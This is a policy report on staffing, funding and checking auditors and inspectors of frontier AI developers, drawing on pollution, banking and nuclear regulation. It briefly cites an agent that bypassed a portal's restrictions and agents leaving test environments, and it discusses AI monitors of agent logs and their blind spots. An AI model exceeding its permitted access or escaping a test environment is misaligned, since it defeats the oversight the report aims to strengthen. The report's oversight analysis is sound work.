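Back-checks are the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a technician could take a second sample and compare it with a legal limit. Two honest evaluators can get different results from the same AI model if they give it different tools or amounts of time. Auditors would have to record the exact model version and every setting so that an inspector could repeat the test. Close agreement between the two results would show that the auditor reported honestly, but not that the test was hard enough. Other facts are easier to verify, such as the date of a test or whether the auditor received all the logs it requested.

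The regulator in Gujarat could act on the audits by closing plants that polluted heavily, which may explain why the worst polluters improved most. Truthful reports about a frontier developer would probably have less effect if no official could act on them.

The experiment also bears on a disagreement about compulsory audits. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from staging tests just to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in the same Jefferson Public Radio report that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with the law. Gujarat's audits were compulsory but mostly worthless under the old system, which supports O'Shaughnessy. However, they became useful while still compulsory, once the plants no longer chose or paid the auditors.

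### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI when it passed two laws. AB 1405 covers every auditor who checks whether a company's controls over an AI system comply with state law. SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk.

Under AB 1405, such auditors must register with California's Government Operations Agency and pay an annual fee. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell these audits without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must not have a financial or other interest that could impair its objectivity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign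 anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. Each report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the limits of the audit. The auditor gives the report to the company, but the law's official digest mentions no requirement to send the state a copy.

An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version is weaker. It bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

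SB 813 calls auditors with the higher status "independent verification organisations". The Government Operations Agency must set criteria for their technical expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The organisations must report every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). They may charge the company they assess market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

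That condition would not have solved the problem in Gujarat. Auditors there had a reason to report clean results even without a contract that paid extra for them, because they knew the plant could hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Under SB 813, developers in California can also switch to a more lenient auditor, or hire none, because the law explicitly makes hiring one voluntary.

The final law gives developers less incentive to hire an auditor than earlier versions of the bill would have. One draft would have given a developer a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved body had certified its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in court. This seems the right choice while the auditors are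 untested, because a complete defence would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient one. Demand for audits may instead come mainly from Illinois, where they become compulsory in 2028.

The legislature also dropped a plan for a state commission to write the standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have set one standard for legal compliance and a stricter one based on best practice. SB 813 requires the state to approve organisations and review their methods, but doesn't specify how safe a model must be. The final law also omits an earlier clause that would have let the state charge these organisations for the cost of overseeing them.

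Governor Newsom brought the timetable forward by an order on 18 September. The agency must now publish its criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in the law. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the register opens, so a prospective auditor should check the order itself.

### The proposals of November 2026

California's proposed shutdown power comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the Government Operations Agency published on 18 November 2026. The agency wrote it with the state's emergency office and took advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI. The report also proposes compulsory checks by independent organisations, which would verify that companies met the state's baseline standards during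 training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Officials could revoke an auditor's state licence if the auditor lost its independence or lacked expertise. Developers would have to give auditors full access to people and information. Wiblin adds that developers would have to prove they complied, and that a court could forbid a company that failed to do so from developing its models further until it did. Without this rule, a developer could frustrate an audit by supplying too few records for the auditor to prove anything.

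The report also recommends that the state consider having officials assign auditors to developers. This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat reform and among the report's most tentative. Licensing auditors would not achieve the same thing, because the state can revoke the licence of an auditor it catches lying but will seldom catch one that chose an easy test to keep a client.

The report suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, to help finance CalCompute, a planned public cloud service that would give more people access to computing for AI. The surcharge would not fund inspectors or back-checks. A developer that bought a more thorough audit would also pay a larger surcharge, which a levy on computing would avoid.

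The legislature would have to pass these proposals. It returned on 7 December, but an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect sooner, but it needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

The table sets the main arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC inspection | Reactor operators, within a budget set by Congress | The NRC | Congress |
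| OTS supervision | The banks | The bank chose the OTS, which chose the examiners | The bank, by changing its charter |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | A central pool | A lottery | The regulator |
| METR's review of the Hugging Face attack | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | Either of them |
| California's laws of 2026 | The developer | The developer | The developer; the state can also remove the auditor's status |
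| California's proposals, with assignment | The developer, plus a surcharge | State officials | State officials |

### Dividing the work between auditors and the state

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine fields, including aviation safety, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the potential harm was great, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could review a company's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. Both would work under public oversight.

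The comparison shows how governments have divided the work but did not measure whether the divisions succeeded. The recommendation is still sensible for AI, mainly because every additional organisation with access to model weights gives thieves another target. But Stein and colleagues note that a private market can adapt faster than a public body, which matters when a new kind of agent needs testing within weeks. They also expect public tendering to slow the deployment of state-appointed auditors, so an inspectorate that assigns auditors should approve a panel in advance.

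An inspectorate can use auditors to collect records, compare a company's conduct with its framework, attempt break-ins and repeat standard tests after each change to a model. The inspectorate should receive the auditors' full findings when the company does, so that nobody can negotiate the wording first.

The inspectorate must still use its own staff for some checks, such as reviewing incident reports, which Illinois's auditors may not be required to examine. Inspectors should also examine the auditors' finances, including fees, free credits and privileged access. Only officials should decide whether to restrict a model, because an auditor with the power to shut down a client's product would face much stronger pressure from that client.

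Above all, the inspectorate has to back-check the auditors by repeating some of their tests. If auditors ran 40 important tests a year at each of ten developers, and the inspectorate repeated a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, it would run 80 tests a year. The staff doing this would need to understand the tests as well as the auditors do.

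## Deciding how many inspectors are needed and what they must know

An official who repeats an auditor's test must understand AI models, but the test result won't show whether the company delayed an incident report or ignored its own safety staff. An inspectorate that also checks for such problems needs at least seven kinds of skill, and few people have more than two or three of them.

### The skills

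- Model evaluators design and repeat tests, and judge whether a company's testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities.
- Training engineers have built large models themselves. They can estimate from compute logs what a company trained, and notice a run that it did not declare.
- Information security specialists check whether a thief could copy the weights, and trace what an agent did after it left its test environment.
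- Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon. An evaluator can count correct answers but may not know which step is hard in a real laboratory.
- Investigators secure records, interview staff and work out who knew what, and when.
- Lawyers choose which power to use, draft the demands, and check that the evidence would satisfy a court.
- Specialists in organisational risk study how a company makes decisions, such as whether its safety team can delay a launch and whether warnings reach the board.

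Engineers who train models may be the hardest staff to replace with clever generalists. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that regulators need people who know how companies train and deploy models even to set a sensible computing threshold or specify what auditors must be able to check.

### Why machine-learning skill is not enough

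A machine-learning researcher studying the Medicare breach would probably want to know why the agent bypassed the portal's restrictions. An inspector would also ask when OpenAI's security team first saw the evidence, who decided to wait a month, and why the company's email said its review had found no access to credentials. To find out, she would have to secure the internal messages before anyone deleted them, interview the people involved separately, and compare their accounts with the logs. Doctoral programs in machine learning don't teach these skills. Researchers also tend to assume that colleagues report their results honestly, and an inspector cannot make that assumption.

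Other regulators have the same gap. Brecknell (2024), in *'Regulators need to be thick-skinned'*, interviewed Marcial Boo, a former head of two British regulators, who said that many regulators know their sectors very well but "can sometimes understand regulation less". He listed skills that all regulators need, including balancing conflicting demands and defending decisions in public. They also need to know when a small step is enough. When Boo ran the body that oversees MPs' expenses, his staff queried a claim for a gazebo. He settled the matter with a phone call, learning that the MP used it to keep dry at constituency events. Similarly, an AI inspector will sometimes learn more, and faster, by phoning an engineer than by demanding every log a company holds.

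### The savings-bank supervisor that lost its staff

An office move in 1983 showed what can happen when experienced supervisors leave. At the time, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's thrifts. The one responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas within months of getting approval, and offered its employees little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them.

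GAO, Congress's auditor, had advised against the move. Its *Anticipated Benefits of Moving Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock* (1981) examined questions including how many employees would relocate, and concluded that other considerations outweighed the benefits.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. The move's official purpose was better transport links, and it had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. Federally chartered thrifts in the district also remained under the same rules as those elsewhere. They measured how much the district's thrifts changed after the move and subtracted the change at thrifts in other districts. This method assumes that, without the move, the two groups would have followed the same trend, as they had in the year before.

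After the move, the share of assets that the district's thrifts held in risky property loans and investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more than elsewhere, controlling for local economic conditions and the thrifts' own finances. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. The thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, looked healthier only because they made more use of accounting devices. Their core capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts, when the average thrift's official capital was only about 3.5% of assets.

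In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of examinations, and the additional risk-taking stopped. The borrowed staff had some effect even though they knew little about the individual thrifts.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive because it applies the relationship between risk and failure in other districts to this one. The insurer also lost more on each failure in the district, by about 30 percentage points as a share of assets, even after adjustment for the thrifts' size and finances. Regulators had closed insolvent thrifts there later, and more of the thrifts' loans were bad. The published article, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the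 same conclusions on risk, failures and costs.

The evidence counts against the obvious rival explanation, that thrifts took more risk because oil prices were falling and Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change in risk-taking.

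Most of those who resigned were supervisors, who could judge the quality of a thrift's loans and managers and press its board to change course. A separate group of federal examiners checked the books for technical compliance. Fewer of them left, but examinations per thrift fell by 28% and many became brief visits. The study cannot separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer and shorter examinations, but it gives no reason to think that a compliance check can replace a supervisor's judgement.

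The study is weaker evidence on how many inspectors are enough, because supervision almost stopped for two years. Other research on staff numbers is mixed. Kandrac and Schlusche cite work by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and a regulator's leniency. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts. The closely supervised banks held safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

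### How inspectors qualify

The Dallas office took at least two years to recover, partly because it had to train its recruits. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) similarly gives a new nuclear inspector 24 months to qualify. After several months of basic training, she can do limited work under close supervision. She then learns a specialism, such as fire protection, cybersecurity or safety culture (the attitudes and habits that affect how seriously a plant's staff take safety).

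At the end, a board of at least three people questions most candidates for about two hours. The chair cannot be the candidate's direct supervisor. The NRC tells boards to describe a situation and ask the candidate what she would do, to limit technical questions, and not to test her recall of facts.

Resident inspectors, who work at a power plant full time, can follow a more practical route. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) lists tasks that a trainee must perform while a mentor watches. In one, the mentor makes an allegation about a plant, and the trainee has to recognise that it is an allegation, judge how urgent it is and record the details accurately. The mentor marks each task "met standards" or "not ready yet". The trainee's branch chief, or a qualified stand-in, also watches her work at a plant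 before the NRC assigns her to a site. For the final assessment, she receives realistic cases 30 to 45 days ahead, works out how to resolve them and defends her answers before a board.

An AI inspectorate could copy this method closely. It could give a trainee the logs of an invented incident and a company report that leaves something out, and have an actor play a nervous engineer. She would have to find the omission, decide which records to secure first, and explain which legal power she would use.

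American bank regulators award their examiners a commission, usually after three to five years. Trainees work on real examinations under commissioned colleagues and must pass formal tests of their judgement. A commissioned examiner can lead an examination and sign the report. In Britain, a nuclear inspector's authority comes from a written warrant, which specifies the legal powers she may use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation recruits many specialists with long experience in industry, so much of their training concerns law and regulatory practice. An inspectorate can use warrants to grant powers in stages. A new AI inspector might be allowed to demand documents after six months but not to order a pause in model training until she had handled several cases.

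Such a system needs good records, because a frontier developer that wanted to overturn a fine would ask whether the inspector was qualified. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) looked for proof that 148 staff had the qualifications their jobs required. It found 85 records in the central systems. Managers supplied 15 more, said that 41 people were still in training, and had no records for the other seven. An earlier inquiry had found resident inspectors in one region checking stores of spent nuclear fuel without the right qualification. The NRC agreed in January 2026 to set up a central system.

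AI changes too much in two years for a new inspectorate to wait that long to begin. Under the NRC's rules, managers can give recruits credit for previous experience, and technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors can support an inspection if a qualified inspector directs them. An AI inspectorate could use a similar approach to start earlier, hiring experienced investigators and bank supervisors and pairing each with an evaluator from a body such as AISI.

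An inspectorate also needs enough people in each specialism. The NRC's inspector general warned in 2021 that the agency had few inspectors qualified to check how plants account for nuclear material, that training one could take more than two years, and that the agency had no plan to speed up the training. An AI inspectorate with only one biologist will have the same problem if she resigns.

### An estimate of 130 staff

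In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. An AI inspectorate that assigned a team of 18 to each of five developers would need 90 people for those teams. Another 40 specialists, shared between the teams, would bring the total to 130.

The split below is one way to fill these posts. Each team has a few people in most fields, while biologists and chemists work centrally because no single developer would keep them busy all year.

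| Skill | In each team | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Training engineering | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Information security | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Law | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Organisational risk | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Team leader | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 40 | 130 |

With this split, 73 of the 130 would be technical or scientific specialists. The shared evaluators would have time for back-checks. With five developers instead of ten, they would repeat 40 of the auditors' tests each year instead of 80. If each test takes one person six weeks, those 40 would occupy five or six people.

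The total depends mainly on how many developers the law covers.

| Assumption | Calculation | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5 × 18 + 40 | 130 |
| Teams of 15 | 5 × 15 + 40 | 115 |
| Teams of 20 | 5 × 20 + 40 | 140 |
| Three developers | 3 × 18 + 40 | 94 |
| Ten developers | 10 × 18 + 40 | 220 |
| Ten developers, five of them with teams of 6 | 5 × 18 + 5 × 6 + 40 | 160 |
| Twice as many shared specialists | 5 × 18 + 80 | 170 |

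These figures assume that everyone is fully trained. If staff instead took two years to qualify, did half as much useful work in that time, and left after six years, a third of them would be trainees at any moment. The inspectorate would then need 156 people to do the work of 130 fully trained ones. If they left after three years, it would need 195. Keeping staff for six years rather than three would therefore save 39 posts, as many as two company teams.

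The comparison with banking could make the estimate of 130 too high or too low. A large bank has far more employees and subsidiaries than a frontier developer, which suggests that AI inspection teams could be smaller. But other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had their own examiners at these banks alongside the Federal Reserve's. Bank supervisors also receive standardised reports, while AI inspectors would have to develop many of their methods as they worked. On balance, 130 seems more likely to be too low than too high, especially as it excludes administrative staff and managers above the teams.

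Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the EU AI Office's safety and compliance units should have at least 200 staff, according to Transformer. That number looks reasonable for Europe, because the calculation that gives 130 staff for five developers gives 220 for the roughly ten that received the Commission's safety questions. The two units had 71 staff in 2026. Filling all 40 posts advertised for 2027 would bring them to 111, still below the 130 needed for five developers.

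### Borrowing expertise

An inspectorate can borrow some of the people it lacks. But borrowing without building up permanent staff can make a regulator more dependent over time, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila.

Secondees are employees on loan from another organisation. They can start quickly and bring current knowledge of how developers work, but they take what they have learned with them when they leave. Secondees from a developer also have a conflict of interest, so universities, AISI and foreign regulators are safer sources. Each secondee should work alongside a permanent official who learns to do the job, and should leave written methods for a successor.

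Expert panels are cheap and quick to set up. They suit questions on which specialists disagree, such as whether a test of biological knowledge is hard enough to be informative. But panel members have other jobs and cannot read a developer's logs every week. The choice of members also affects the advice. Von Knebel cites an earlier EU expert group that wrote ethical guidelines for AI. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and the final text left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. An inspectorate should publish its panel's advice and explain any decision not to follow it, so that outsiders can see whether the panel has any influence.

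Contractors can supply many people at short notice, or rare facilities such as a laboratory where chemists can check a model's instructions. The inspectorate still needs staff who know enough to specify the work and recognise a bad result. It can also become dependent on one supplier. If the contractor owns the test software, the inspectorate cannot repeat last year's tests after changing suppliers, so the contract should give the inspectorate the code, the settings and the raw results.

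AI tools could help most with the volume of records, since no team of 18 can read billions of agent runs. If a tool searched a billion runs and flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would still have 100,000 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that is about ten years of work for one person, or a year of work for more than half of an 18-person company team.

Inspectors also need to know what the tool misses. A model may miss the same kinds of misbehaviour as the inspected developer's own monitoring, particularly if that developer also built the model. METR faced this difficulty when it used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. An inspectorate could run a model with openly available weights on its own machines, so that no developer could withdraw access or see what inspectors were looking for. Such a model may be less capable than the developers' best. To measure its error rate, staff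 could insert known violations into a copy of the logs and count how many the model found. If it found 60 of 100, inspectors would know not to treat a clean result as proof that no violation had occurred.

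## Setting pay and recruiting

More than half of the 130 staff estimated above would be technical or scientific specialists, and many of them could earn far more at the companies they inspect. A government will struggle to match that pay. Nationality rules also exclude some good candidates, and others take a different job while a public body is still processing their application.

### The pay gap

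The EU AI Office appears to pay the least. The European Commission did not state a salary when it advertised its enforcement posts for 2027, but it placed the technology specialists in function group IV of its contract staff. Basic pay in that group is €4,449 to €9,335 a month, or about €53,400 to €112,000 a year, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025).

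Recruits start well below the top of the pay scale. At the European Defence Agency, another EU body, contract staff need at least 17 years' experience to enter at grade 16, where pay starts at about €77,300 a year (*Remuneration*, 2025). If the Commission grades recruits the same way, a specialist with ten years' experience would start at about €60,400.

These figures understate the value of the job, because EU staff pay little tax and may receive allowances for children and for moving abroad. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, a specialist recruited in the 2024 round with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,670 a month, or €6,170 with two small children.

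AISI pays more, offering most recruits £65,000 to £145,000 in September 2026 to research whether developers' safeguards work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team*. It gets around civil-service pay bands by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. AISI pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension but nothing on the allowance, which saves it about £20,000 a year on each recruit at that level.

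Total pay for a level 4 post has not risen with base salary, because the allowance has shrunk by the same amount. An older, undated advertisement by the AI Security Institute offered the same £85,000 to £95,000, but on a base salary of £42,495 instead of £47,355.

The US government's CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI) offered technical staff $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026, according to *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist. NIST runs its own pay system, but each maximum equals that year's ceiling on most American civil-service salaries.

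Anthropic's *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards* is probably the job at a developer that most closely matches an inspectorate's technical work. It involved designing tests of whether a model is safe and paid $320,000 to $405,000, plus company shares. A more senior research post, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, offers $350,000 to $850,000.

The table converts these salaries at $1.18 to the euro and $1.35 to the pound.

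| Post | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, technology specialist | €53,400–€112,000 | $63,000–$132,000 |
| AISI, research engineer or scientist | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 |
| CAISI, member of technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | $122,000–$197,000 |
| Anthropic, safety evaluation | $320,000–$405,000, plus shares | $320,000–$405,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic, safeguards research | $350,000–$850,000 | $350,000–$850,000 |

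The lowest salary for Anthropic's evaluation job is more than 60% above the highest at AISI or CAISI, and about 4.5 times what the AI Office would probably pay a specialist with ten years' experience. Shares can make the gap much larger. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025. A few very large awards may have raised that average, and staff cannot always sell shares in a private company when they want to. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring good AI engineers.

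The pay gap is probably smaller for other skills. An investigator or a specialist in organisational risk is unlikely to have a $400,000 offer from an AI company, so the inspectorate needs a special pay scale mainly for model evaluators, training engineers and information security specialists.

### Obstacles other than pay

#### Nationality

The AI Office hires only EU citizens and CAISI only US citizens. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil-service rules. Anthropic also sponsors visas.

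The EU's rule limits its recruitment more than the number of its citizens would suggest. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few European AI specialists and that many move to the United States for higher pay. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described an unwritten political wish for staff from many member states, which narrows the choice further.

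#### Slow procedures

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that hiring at the AI Office takes several months and that some candidates have taken other jobs while they waited. The current round could take longer, because applicants had to respond by 8 September 2026 for posts that the Commission will fill during 2027, if the budget allows. They must also register in a separate EU database and pass a multiple-choice test.

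AISI's hiring process can be long, with up to six stages, including a technical assessment and a research interview. But candidates apply for a defined job, and most stages test whether they can do it. CAISI has special permission to hire directly because of what NIST calls a "severe shortage of candidates", so its managers can choose any qualified applicant without scoring and ranking them all.

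#### Security clearance

Security vetting limits AISI's openness to foreigners. Two common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* reproduces an AISI advertisement for a chemical and biological weapons specialist that required the highest level, which largely restricted the post to British citizens. An inspectorate that required that level for every post would lose most of the benefit of opening recruitment to foreigners.

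#### Location

AI Office staff work in Brussels, but Pal said that sought-after European specialists often prefer AI centres such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. CAISI has an office in San Francisco as well as Washington, so it can recruit near the developers, but it expects staff to work in person. AISI allows hybrid work, and its staff can use offices in six cities outside London.

#### Fixed-term contracts

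The AI Office hires contract staff for one year at first and can keep them for at most six. CAISI's technical appointments can last up to four years without a new competition. New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial and lose their jobs at the end of it unless officials certify in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. An engineer with a family may reasonably hesitate to leave a permanent job on those terms.

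Short contracts are also expensive for the inspectorate. If training takes two years, as in the earlier estimate, the inspectorate needs about 173 people to do the work of 130 when all staff leave after four years, or 156 when they leave after six.

#### Political uncertainty

Higher salaries would not solve all of CAISI's recruiting problems. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that in November the center still had no permanent director and that the government had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. A specialist who values scientific independence might refuse to work under that arrangement, even at twice the pay.

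### Why AISI hired faster than the AI Office

AISI opened in 2023 and had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The AI Office opened in 2024 and had just over 125 staff when Transformer compared the two in autumn 2025. AISI's earlier start explains only part of the difference, because at least two people had moved from the AI Office to AISI that year.

The British government gave AISI more money and freedom than the AI Office had. AISI started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and could recruit abroad and add technical allowances. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. Another explanation, from Uuk, is that many AISI staff can concentrate on advanced models without having to run a regulatory regime. That may attract researchers who would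 rather run experiments than build legal cases.

CAISI's top salary is almost the same as AISI's and its lowest is higher, yet it has less than a third of AISI's staff. Competitive public pay was therefore not enough to build a large staff without a large budget and a wide pool of candidates. The three bodies differ in too many ways to rank the causes, but a government that copied AISI's salaries while keeping the EU's nationality rule and timetable should expect to recruit less successfully than AISI did.

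The AI Office has still hired good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. AISI has not kept all of its best-known recruits. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving, whom it hired from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist.

### Regulators that left the ordinary pay scale

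#### American bank regulators

The savings-bank law of 1989, passed after the failures described in the previous section, let federal bank regulators set pay outside the General Schedule, the standard US civil-service pay scale. It also directed them to keep their pay and benefits comparable with one another's, so that they would not compete for the same examiners. The law's effect on turnover is hard to isolate because the law also abolished the old savings-bank regulator and reorganised the others.

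An earlier change gives better evidence about vacancies. In July 1985 the savings-bank regulator moved its roughly 700 examiners from the civil service to the payrolls of the regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which could pay more and were free of federal limits on staff numbers. The examination and supervision force roughly doubled within about two years. Higher pay and permission to hire came at the same time, so either could have caused the growth, but an inspectorate would need both.

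GAO reported in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000, many of them for better-paid work. In January 2002, Congress gave the SEC pay powers like those of the bank regulators, and turnover fell. The stock-market slump of those years probably also helped, because Wall Street had fewer jobs for the SEC's lawyers and accountants.

#### The British nuclear inspectorate

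In the late 2000s, Britain's nuclear inspectorate was dozens of inspectors short while the government was planning new reactors. Experienced nuclear engineers could earn more in the industry, and the inspectorate was then part of the Health and Safety Executive, whose pay scales covered many kinds of safety inspector. Around 2009 the government approved higher pay for nuclear inspectors, and recruitment improved. The recession had also made secure public jobs more attractive, so higher pay may not fully explain the improvement.

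In 2014 the government also made the Office for Nuclear Regulation a public corporation outside the civil service, with more freedom over its staff and pay. The office charges most of its costs to the nuclear industry, so raising inspectors' pay costs taxpayers little.

#### The American audit regulator

Congress went furthest with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The 2002 law that created it required it to pay staff at levels comparable to private-sector jobs. The PCAOB started with no staff and had hired several hundred people within about three years. It never used the ordinary pay scale, so it has no turnover rate under that scale to compare with its later one.

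The pay eventually became a political target. The PCAOB's chair earned about $673,000 and its other members about $547,000, several times the salary of the SEC chair who oversees them. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the plan out of the final budget law. The SEC then cut the PCAOB chair's pay for 2026 by about half and the other members' by about 40%.

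The attack focused on a few top salaries, although the board depends far more on its hundreds of inspectors. An AI inspectorate could reduce the risk of a similar attack by paying its director an ordinary senior official's salary and some of its engineers more. Some managers would find that uncomfortable, but it would be easier to defend in a hearing.

### What experiments show about pay and applicants

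Public employers sometimes worry that high pay will attract people who care only about money. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi tested this in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), using a 2011 drive by Mexico's federal government to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The government advertised the job at 106 sites, and a lottery decided whether each site offered 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. About 2,250 people applied and took tests of intelligence, personality and public-service motivation.

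The higher wage attracted more applicants, and they scored higher on the intelligence test, had earned more in their previous jobs, and were at least as committed to public service as those at the lower-wage sites. Of the people offered a job, 58% accepted at the higher wage, compared with 43% at the lower one. A 1% rise in pay increased the number of people the government could recruit by about 2%.

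Candidates were less likely to accept a post in a distant or troubled municipality, but the higher wage partly offset this. The AI Office might similarly persuade some reluctant candidates to move to Brussels by paying more.

The lottery makes the experiment strong evidence about who applies and who accepts, but the experiment did not measure whether the better-paid recruits did the job better. Later experiments on health workers give mixed evidence on whether pay and career incentives attract less motivated recruits. In Uganda, Deserranno (2019) found that advertising higher earnings attracted more applicants but put off some of the most public-spirited, who took the pay as a sign that the job was less about helping people. In Zambia, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) found that recruits who had seen posters stressing career prospects made 29% more household visits than those who had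 seen posters stressing service to the community.

None of these results transfers directly to AI specialists. Even the lower Mexican wage was more than most local workers earned, while the AI Office offers engineers a fraction of what they could earn elsewhere. The Mexican government raised pay by a third, but the AI Office would have to pay several times its current salary to match even the bottom of Anthropic's range. A moderate rise might have little effect if the salary remained far below every other offer. It might have a large effect if enough specialists would accept a big pay cut but not an enormous one, and AISI's recruitment suggests that some would.

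The experiments are more useful as evidence about motivation. They give little reason to keep pay low as a test of commitment, but the Ugandan result suggests that an inspectorate offering high salaries should advertise the job's public purpose as prominently as the pay.

### What 130 inspectors would cost

Paying 130 staff an average salary of $150,000, close to the middle of CAISI's range, would cost $19.5 million a year. The annual cost would rise to $52 million at $400,000, near the top of Anthropic's range for safety evaluation, and to $130 million at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million. These totals exclude pensions, offices and computing.

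The table compares each total with three public budgets and with OpenAI's revenue. CAISI's figure is its yearly funding from Congress, excluding a separate government loan, and the AI Office's is its initial funding of €46.5 million. OpenAI's 2025 revenue is estimated at about $13 billion. Stock worth $1.5 million for each of 4,000 employees comes to $6 billion, which was 46.2% of revenue according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

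| Average pay | Annual cost | Share of CAISI's budget ($10 million) | Share of the AI Office's initial funding ($55 million) | Share of AISI's budget ($89 million) | Share of OpenAI's revenue ($13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $19.5 million | 195% | 35% | 22% | 0.15% |
| $400,000 | $52 million | 520% | 95% | 58% | 0.4% |
| $1 million | $130 million | 1,300% | 236% | 146% | 1% |

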